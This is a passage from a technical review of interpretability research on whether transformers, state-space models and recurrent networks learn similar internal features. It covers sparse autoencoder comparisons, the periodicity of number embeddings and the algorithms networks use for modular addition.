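Wang and colleagues therefore compared the features that sparse autoencoders find. Here fᵢ(x) is how active feature i in the autoencoder's dictionary is for an activation vector x, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

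‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input, so each one tends to stand for something specific. The autoencoder requires only activation vectors, so it works the same way on any architecture.

As with whole representations, we can't compare the directions themselves between two models, but we can run both models on the same text and check whether two features are active on the same tokens. For feature i in Pythia, the score is its correlation with the best match among all the features in Mamba:

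ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, uⱼ)

Here vᵢ lists the activations of the Pythia feature on a million tokens of web text, and uⱼ does the same for a Mamba feature.

Pythia-160M has 12 layers and Mamba-130M has 24. Both have activation vectors of length 768 and use the same tokeniser. Wang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer. Their baselines included a second Pythia trained from another seed and a second set of autoencoders trained on the first Pythia.

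| Comparison | What differs | Mean best-match correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, new autoencoders | autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythias | also the model's random seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | also the architecture | 0.74 |

The change of architecture therefore accounts for little of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. Retraining the autoencoders lowered the correlation by 0.19, changing the model's seed lowered it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only 0.02 more. Matching features also tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually had its best match around Mamba's layer 8. Repeating the experiment with RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

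The comparison gives Mamba one small advantage. Because Mamba has twice as many layers, the search for a best match covers about 590,000 features, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia, and a larger search is more likely to find a good match by chance. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave higher correlations even though it covered fewer features. But Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, so we can't use this result to judge how much the larger search helped.

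### Simple features match best

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs and found mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 mostly had no identifiable pattern. GPT-4o's ratings of each feature's complexity confirmed that more complex features tended to have weaker matches.

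Two features for an opening bracket are active on exactly the same tokens, with nearly the same strength each time. Two features for "feelings of togetherness" could both respond to that theme, but their correlation would be lower if one responded more strongly to families and the other to sports teams.

The average of 0.74 therefore overstates how similar the two models' abstract features are. If the top 30% of features average 0.97, the rest average about 0.64. The models were also almost certain to share many token features, because both have to distinguish the same tokens and both have a residual stream that can carry a token's identity from layer to layer.

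Wang and colleagues try to control for complexity by subtracting each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features. However, a token feature scores near 1 in both comparisons and a meaningless feature scores low in both, so their small differences are weak evidence of shared concepts. The main result doesn't depend on these features. Even if the whole gap of 0.02 came from the 70% of features outside the top group, their gap would be only about 0.03, but for some individual features the difference was larger than 0.2.

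### A second comparison with Mamba

Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reach an even stronger conclusion about similarity, but also suggest that Mamba groups some features differently because of its architecture. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. Instead of a correlation they used the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

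J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In one comparison, researchers counted 99.98% of Mamba's features as "aligned" with a Pythia feature. The percentage makes the features look much more similar than they are, because the researchers counted any score above 0.35 as aligned and chose that cut-off after seeing the scores. Each Mamba feature's best match scored between 0.234 and 0.411. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means that both are active on only about 520 tokens.

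The comparison also lacks a baseline for unrelated features. Two independent features that are each active on a fraction p of all tokens have an expected similarity of p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 when p is 0.5. Any activation above zero counted as active, so features could have had high values of p. It's also suspicious that no pair came close to 1, given how well single-token features matched in the work of Wang and colleagues. The 99.98% figure is therefore very weak evidence for universality.

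The evidence that architecture affects which inputs a feature groups together is weaker still, since it rests on one pair of features. A Mamba feature responded to times in tables, but also to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish title. Its best match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba has to merge unrelated bits of formatting because its state has a fixed size, while attention lets Pythia keep them separate.

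But the Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 features and the Pythia one had 32,768. A smaller dictionary has to merge more things, whatever the architecture. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the merged items all concern formatting, a pattern they consider too orderly to result from a shortage of features. That isn't convincing, because a small dictionary would probably also merge rare items of a similar kind. They rightly present the idea as a hypothesis. Testing it would require dictionaries of equal size and many more feature pairs.

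### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder does this for two models. It gives each feature one activation but a separate direction in each model, and a feature counts as shared if its two directions have similar lengths. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to compare an ordinary five-layer transformer with a mixture-of-experts version, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. They counted 18,940 shared features, 3,226 found only in the ordinary model and 910 only in the mixture-of-experts model.

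These numbers depend heavily on the method. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated sharing, and switched to a version that forces some features to have the same direction in both models. But the models were trained separately, so their coordinates are arbitrary, and we should expect unrelated directions even for a feature that both models have. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much the two designs share.

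Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid this problem by giving every model its own encoder and decoder. They trained one dictionary on four transformers of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. For each piece of text, the models usually choose the active features together:

1. Each model's encoder computes an activation for every feature.
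2. The method divides these activations by their overall size, so that no model dominates, and adds them up across models.
3. The features with the highest totals stay active, and each model's decoder rebuilds its own activations from them.
4. Each decoder also rebuilds its model's activations from the other models' feature values, which encourages a feature to mean the same thing everywhere.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are selected, so the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

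The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When features were selected independently for each model, a typical feature's activations in two models had a correlation of 0.785, about 1.8 times as high as when features were matched across separately trained dictionaries. The researchers then froze the features and added Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, by training only a new encoder and decoder for it. The shared dictionary explained 97% as much variance in Qwen as Qwen's own dictionary did, and Qwen's features correlated with those of the original models about as well as the original models' features correlated with each other.

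This shows that a common vocabulary can describe all five models, but not that they would have developed it independently, because training pushed the features to agree. The hybrid's encoder also learned to reproduce choices that the four transformers had already made. An untrained network might also reproduce some of these choices, since every model reads the same text. The hybrid still has a residual stream, and a quarter of its blocks use full attention.

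Models with similar features may still use them differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature's label fitted the contexts in which the feature was active, and these scores correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for each feature's effects on the model's output correlated at only 0.48, and the paper describes functional alignment as partial.

Researchers have used both approaches on vision models. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched several of them for individual units that match across networks, which they named Rosetta neurons. Such a search can show that some units are shared, but most neurons may still have no match. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders, in which one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data and all the models decode it. The training objective rewards sharing, as it does in SharedSAE. When Ognev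 and colleagues applied the method to their four language models, it explained 76% of the variance, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries.

### How far we can trust sparse autoencoders

All of this assumes that the features an autoencoder finds are really in the network. One reason to doubt this is that training an autoencoder twice on the same data often gives different features. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features recurred between two runs on the language model Llama-3-8B.

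*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or form. Together, though, they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. The runs divide that region into features differently, just as two maps of the same area can have differently rotated grids. This suggests that we should compare groups of features across architectures as well as single features, because a low match between single features doesn't prove that the models differ.

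A second problem affects the features that seem most important. Some transformers produce huge activations at a few positions, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

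Suppose the autoencoder has to rebuild the vector (10, 0). It can use one feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 8.33, because their second entries cancel. Many autoencoders limit only how many features are active, so training does not strongly favor the first solution, and each run produces a different set of partly cancelling features. Deleting one of the two features leaves the other's second entry uncancelled, and the resulting large error makes the deleted feature look important.

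A penalty on total activation favours the first solution, since 10 is less than 16.7. In Pythia-160M, the top 50 features recurred 96.5% of the time with such a penalty, but only 9% of the time with the common TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Wang and colleagues used the same model and this kind of penalty, so the problem probably affected their results much less. Removing the dominant direction before training also fixed most of the problem for TopK, but it did not make the whole dictionary reproducible, as only 44% to 68% of all features recurred across models.

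The dominant direction also inflates the variance explained, which is the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality. Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. An autoencoder can therefore score almost perfectly while leaving out much of what we would want to compare.

The most serious objection comes from untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the result. They had a language model explain each feature, then tested how well the explanations predicted where the features were active. In many cases the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a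 control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to near chance.

In models with random weights, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already made up of sparse elements, and that random networks may largely preserve this structure or even add to it.

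Combined with the trend in complexity, this undermines the evidence for universality that looks strongest. The features that match almost perfectly between Pythia and Mamba are mostly token features, which a network can have without training. Wang and colleagues didn't compare untrained models, so we don't know how much of the 0.74 reflects learning. Matching the features of a randomly initialized Pythia with those of a randomly initialized Mamba would be an easy way to find out.

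These objections weaken the comparison with a second Pythia model less, because unstable autoencoders and token features affect both comparisons. Together with the moderate correlations between more complex features, which random models mostly lack, this comparison is fairly good evidence that Mamba learns many of the same features as a transformer of similar size. It is weaker evidence that the remaining differences are small, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model agree at only 0.81, and a method this noisy could miss real differences between architectures. Since Pythia, Mamba and RWKV all have residual streams, the result shows only that attention isn't necessary to learn these features.

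### A comparison without autoencoders

Another kind of experiment avoids autoencoders by using artificial data for which theory predicts the representation's structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produce one of three symbols, and the other two each produce one of four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The network receives only the token's number, with no indication that five processes produced it.

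To predict the next token, the network has to track what the past reveals about each process. Two numbers per process are enough, so a "factored" representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A "joint" representation, which tracks every combination of hidden states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. If the processes are independent, both allow equally good predictions.

Transformers learned the factored representation. Capturing 95% of the variance in their activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint representation would have needed about 135. The result was similar in a transformer with 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room for a joint representation. The directions for different processes also became nearly perpendicular.

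The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Uncertainty about whether a given token is genuine affects the estimates of all five processes at once, so factoring them into separate estimates loses information. Even when half of the tokens were random, the transformers' representations first settled at about 10 dimensions and expanded only later in training. This is a simplicity bias if we measure simplicity by the number of dimensions.

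Shai and colleagues also trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on the version without noise. In every case, a linear map could recover the state of all five processes, and the number of dimensions was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. But the preference for the factored representation was less sharp. A recurrent network of width 32 used about 10 dimensions, one of width 64 used about 16, and an LSTM of width 32 behaved like the recurrent network of width 64. Networks this small couldn't have held the 242 dimensions of the joint prediction, so a recurrent network of width 256 is a better test. It also ended up closer to the factored representation.

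This is some of the best evidence that a learned way of organising information doesn't depend on attention or on residual connections between layers, since these recurrent networks have neither. The transformers also started with a quite different representation, so they didn't already have this one before training. But the data are far simpler than language, and most of the sequences were only eight tokens long. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the weaker preference in recurrent networks comes from their inductive bias or from how training unfolds.

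The experiment may also help explain why sparse autoencoders are unstable. The network represents one process in a two-dimensional region with no natural pair of axes, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks representations into single directions. Different runs could easily divide such a region in different ways, which would fit the unstable features and stable regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found in language models.

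## Number representations and modular addition as test cases

Numbers are easier to study than text in general. Nobody has a full list of the features that a language model should learn from text, so it is hard to say which ones two models should share. But every whole number has a last digit, so researchers can check whether a network represents it. Modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, has well-understood methods, so researchers can also check which one a network uses.

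### Waves in the number embeddings

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The tokeniser of the language model Llama-3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. If we put these embeddings in numerical order, we can measure how strongly they rise and fall with a period of T:

power at T = ‖Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πin/T)‖² / N

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, and N is how many numbers there are. High power at T = 10 means the embeddings have a component that repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does.

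Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes in power at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, an agreement they call spectral convergence. The models included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the state-space model Mamba, a modern LSTM variant, and GloVe, an older method that assigns vectors to words without a deep network. But the same spikes appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

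A stricter test is whether we can read a number's remainder from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each possible remainder a score based on a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and tested it on numbers it hadn't seen. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means chance accuracy, and a κ of 100% means perfect accuracy. With ten possible remainders, a κ of 85% means the probe gets about 87% of numbers right. Fu and colleagues call it geometric convergence when a probe succeeds.

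### Why a spike is not enough

Embeddings can have a clear spike even if no linear probe can read the remainder. To show this, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n, and give it the embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Suppose T = 2, so that r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. With A = 1, the numbers from 0 to 7 get these embeddings:

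| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

If B is 0.1, a cut at 0.6 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. If B is 1.2, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut gets more than five of the eight right. The power at period 2 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings and the sum of the even numbers'. That difference is 4, so the power is 4²/8 = 2. The power at the next lower frequency is much smaller, at 0.84 when B is 1.2 and less than 0.01 when B is 0.1.

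With 1,000 numbers and T = 10, a large enough B keeps the accuracy of any linear probe at or below 10.9%, however large the spike is. The probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the groups are compared with how much the numbers within each group vary, and the spectrum doesn't show that.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that no linear probe can beat chance without power at the harmonics of T. This is true of the probe they used, logistic regression, which learns nothing when all the groups have the same average, but it isn't true of every linear probe. If 0 and 2 have embeddings −1 and 1, while 1 and 3 both have embedding 0, the power at period 2 is zero, but a cut at 0.5 correctly classifies three of the four numbers as even or odd.

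### Four architectures trained on the same text

To compare architectures, the researchers trained a transformer, Mamba-2, an LSTM and Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network with a linear update) from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Most of the models had about 320 million parameters. The researchers also varied the optimiser, using either AdamW (a standard version of Adam) or Muon (a newer method for training hidden layers). The table shows κ in per cent for the last digit.

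| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

All four had the spikes, and the LSTM's power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's probe failed because its representations of numbers with the same last digit differed greatly in some directions, which obscured the periodic signal. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

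The separable groups don't require attention, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 have them too. The ranking of architectures depended on the optimiser, with the transformer first under Muon and Mamba-2 first under AdamW. Changing the optimiser affected the transformer's result more than replacing the transformer with either linear recurrent network under the same optimiser.

When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, κ rose from chance to 85 for telling odd from even and to 39 for identifying the last digit. A claim that an effect depends on a particular component needs this kind of test. The result concerns what training puts into the embeddings, not the effect of residual connections on random networks.

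The experiment doesn't show that residual connections are the whole explanation, since the repaired LSTM was still far behind. The LSTM also lacked the normalisation that the other three models had, and it had only 232 million parameters. Some separation between the groups is possible without residual connections, since the word-embedding method word2vec has none and reached 29.3 on the same text. Residual connections may have helped mainly by making the LSTM easier to train. The spectrum of the original LSTM's embeddings closely resembled that of the raw counts, so the model may have learned little about numbers beyond how common they are.

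The probe also reads only the embeddings, so the original LSTM could still have worked out last digits in later layers.

### Which information in the text matters

Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer with Muon again, each time withholding some of the information in the text. In some runs, they left the text unchanged and only restricted which tokens could influence each other.

| Change | κ for the last digit |
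|---|---|
| none | 85.4 |
| at most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| at most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| context of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| no two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

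The spikes remained after every change, including random replacement, so they depend only on how often each number appears. The separable groups depend most on the words around a number, since swapping in numbers from other documents reduced κ by 57 points, but other numbers in the passage and a longer context also help.

The model trained on the original text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the model trained on random replacements. This suggests that separable groups are useful, but the second model had also seen only numbers that made no sense in context, which could have slowed it down in other ways.

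A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, but the probe for that remainder reached only 63.5, compared with 85.4 for the last digit. An arrangement of the ten digits in order around a circle would explain this gap. Digits with the same remainder, such as 3 and 8, would be opposite each other, and a linear probe can't group several such pairs at once. A low κ can therefore mean that the information is present but arranged in a way that a linear probe can't easily read.

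The differences between good architectures may also shrink with more training. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models, including two Mambas. All but GPT-2, the smallest, were larger than the models they had trained themselves. In all eight, κ was above 98 for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, κ was at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, the largest, where it reached 84.4.

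### Learning from sums instead of text

Models can also acquire these groups from arithmetic, but whether they do depends on the tokeniser. Llama-3's tokeniser splits long numbers into three-digit tokens. To add 123,456 and 654,789, a model has to produce 245 as the last token, because 456 + 789 = 1,245 and the 1 carries over. In effect, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,000.

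Transformers trained only on nine-digit addition had almost perfect groups for 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. When every number and answer fitted into a single token, so no sum wrapped round, the spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

The number base also matters. Training on sums in base 15 led to groups for 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 led to none. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so sums in those bases split into two smaller problems, while sums in base 16 can't. This explanation is incomplete, because small networks learn periodic representations for sums modulo 113, which is prime.

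### Symmetry in word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives periodic representations from how often words occur near each other in text. Methods such as word2vec choose vectors whose inner products approximate M(i, j), the logarithm of how many times more often words i and j occur close together than they would if they were independent. The same ratio appears in the argument by Huh and colleagues about contrastive learning. Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors consist of pairs of sine and cosine waves if M has translation symmetry, meaning that it depends only on how far apart two words are in a cycle. For example, M would be the same for January and March as for June and August.

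For example, suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. We can reproduce these values exactly by placing spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are four points on a circle. We don't have to specify in advance that the year is cyclic.

In real data there are also faster waves, but they are weaker. Karkada and colleagues found that M falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time, in which case a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to

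√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ describes how slowly M falls off. The slowest wave, with one cycle per year, is therefore the strongest, which is why months form a circle. The same theory predicts that historical years, which don't repeat, lie along an open curve with ripples, and that the main directions for US states vary slowly across the map. The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia well, and also the internal representations of a large language model.

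When the researchers removed all information about how often one month appears near another, word vectors with 1,000 entries still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal (for example, "ski" goes with December more than with August), so together they determine where each month belongs. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports a similar result for weekdays, which form a cycle in the next-token statistics of a collection of 36 billion tokens before any training.

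Karkada and colleagues suggest that such geometry is largely independent of architecture. Their proof covers only word-embedding methods, and the deep networks they compared with it were transformers. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the LSTM didn't develop separable groups even though it learned from the same text as the other models, which limits the claim. The statistics can explain why a periodic arrangement can be learned, but a given network may still fail to learn it.

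### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is a more demanding test because we can ask which algorithm a network uses as well as what it represents. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 when p = 12, as on a clock face. Researchers usually choose a prime such as 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs, few enough to check every one.

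In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named that method the clock and described a second one, the pizza. With 9 + 5 and p = 12, the clock works as follows:

1. Place the numbers on a circle, with 30° per unit. The 9 is at 270°, which is the point (0, −1), and the 5 is at 150°, which is (−0.87, 0.5).
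2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new horizontal coordinate is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new vertical one is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.
3. Compare the result with each possible answer. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, so the answer 2 gets the highest score, 1, while 1 and 3 get 0.87.

The pizza starts with the same circle but doesn't multiply the inputs:

1. Place 9 and 5 on the circle as before.
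2. Take the point halfway between them, (−0.43, −0.25). It is at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.5 from the centre.
3. Double the angle. Twice 210° is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
4. Compare the result with each possible answer. The answer 2 wins again, but all the scores are now multiplied by the distance, 0.5.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 30° and the midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210°, but doubling either angle gives the same direction, 60°. The midpoints for each answer therefore lie along one line through the centre, like the centre lines of two opposite pizza slices.

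A ReLU layer can double the angle approximately by using absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), the new coordinates are |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. Here these are 0.18 and 0.35, a point at about 63°, which is still closest to the answer 2. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that trained networks do this more accurately by spreading the work over many neurons. If s is the midpoint's angle and γ is the angle of a possible answer, then

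∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − γ)

with φ running over a full circle. Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve, so the sum over neurons approximates the integral.

The pizza algorithm does poorly on pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the sums are different. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

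### One algorithm or several?

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one that gave every position a fixed, equal weight, which makes it essentially an MLP. The score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs in the pizza algorithm, but not in the clock algorithm. "Distance irrelevance", which is higher when the score depends less on this difference, was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle of the fixed-attention network, while the clock formula explained 75%.

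They then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of normal attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. They infer that attention provides the multiplication the clock requires. If so, the clock might seem specific to attention.

A recurrent network without attention provides evidence against this. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) trained a plain tanh network on sums modulo 113. The network placed the numbers on six circles, and its final state contained the cosine and sine of the summed angles, with errors of less than 2%. The pizza algorithm depends on the difference between the inputs, which should have caused much larger errors, so the result looks more like the clock algorithm. Removing any one circle left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, and removing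 all six reduced it to chance.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one modular sum with several that have smaller moduli. For example, to find 11 + 8 modulo 15, we can find the sum modulo 3, which is 1, and modulo 5, which is 4. The answer is 4, the only number from 0 to 14 with both remainders.

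A prime such as 59 can't be split in this way, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron responds to a wave of some frequency f, so it is active for numbers near the peaks of that wave. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. One frequency narrows down the answer without settling it. With a single circle and p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and its closest rival 0.994. A rival that is close on one circle is usually further away on others, so adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out. For a modulus n, the correct answer leads every rival by at least a share δ of the top score, with probability at least ρ, if the number m of randomly chosen frequencies satisfies

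m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a lead of 10% with a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough when n = 59, and seven when n = 590.

This account makes testable predictions. In MLPs and in both kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it exactly. In networks of one to four layers, the researchers could also replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy in most of the settings they tried.

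The one exception to the small number of frequencies was MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding either a layer or learned embeddings changes this. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is rather loose when the modulus is prime, since the network doesn't solve any smaller sums.

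### Comparing shapes

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), by largely the same group, compares the shapes that the networks' activations form. The group trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59. Two designs were the transformers with fixed and normal attention. The other two were MLP-Add, which adds the embeddings of the two numbers before its first layer, and MLP-Concat, which puts the embeddings side by side.

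The input to a typical neuron in the first MLP layer has the form

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the layer has information only about the sum of the two points on the circle, and its activations form a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the layer keeps the two angles separate. Its activations then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions here.

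MLP-Add and both transformers formed discs, and MLP-Concat formed a torus. In the examples the researchers examined, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first three designs, while MLP-Concat needed four dimensions of about equal importance. The researchers also measured how far apart the designs were in their distributions of where neurons were most active, with zero meaning identical distributions. The distance was about 0.03 between the two transformers, 0.10 and 0.12 between them and MLP-Add, and 0.17 to 0.29 between MLP-Concat and the others.

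The two MLPs were therefore less alike than MLP-Add and a transformer. The groups differ in how they combine the two numbers before the first MLP layer. MLP-Add has to form a disc because each of its neurons receives only the sum of the embeddings. The transformer with normal attention could weight the two numbers differently, so its disc is more informative. That disc is evidence against the idea that attention does the clock's multiplication, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a few neurons in that transformer that responded to the summed angle.

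They conclude that all four designs use the same map from a torus to a circle, since a disc is a flattened torus. But any network that adds correctly would do this almost automatically. If each number is represented as a point on a circle, pairs of numbers form a torus, and if the answers also lie on a circle, correct addition maps the torus to that circle.

The two transformers also differ from each other. Their distributions on Zhong and colleagues' measures overlap but are clearly different. Yip and colleagues found that the scores of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock's than the simple pizza formula predicts, because extra waves of twice the frequency compensate for opposite pairs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial data made with the other, so a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other.

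### How the level of description changes the answer

Whether two of these networks "do the same thing" depends on how much detail we include. Many MLPs, transformers and a recurrent network all place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies, so at that level of detail they do the same thing. Even that description may not fit every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained counted as circular, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did, but their criterion was strict and would exclude a network that mixed two frequencies along one direction.

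Even two copies of the same architecture differ when examined closely. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. The waves also vary in shape. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found ReLU networks whose input weights were closer to square waves than to smooth cosines.

The right level of description depends on what we want to predict. The approximate remainder algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, whether the network is a clock or a pizza. But we need to know which it is to predict which sums will go wrong when part of the network is damaged. When only one circle was left, Zhong and colleagues' pizza network got every sum wrong at certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend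 on the difference.

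## Which mechanisms depend on attention and which on the residual stream

Researchers have traced a few circuits in ordinary language models and in networks that only add numbers. Transformers and Mamba both have a residual stream, but only transformers have attention, so a mechanism that appears in both doesn't need attention. Showing that a mechanism needs the residual stream is harder, because nearly every model studied has one.

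### Induction in a transformer

The best-studied circuit is induction, which continues a repeated pattern. After "a b c a b", a model with this circuit predicts "c". *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the steps on this sequence:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. Position 3 now contains two facts, that its own token is c and that the token before it was b.
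2. In a later layer, an "induction head" at position 5 forms a query from its own token, b. Its keys come from what the first head wrote, so the query matches position 3, the only position that follows a b.
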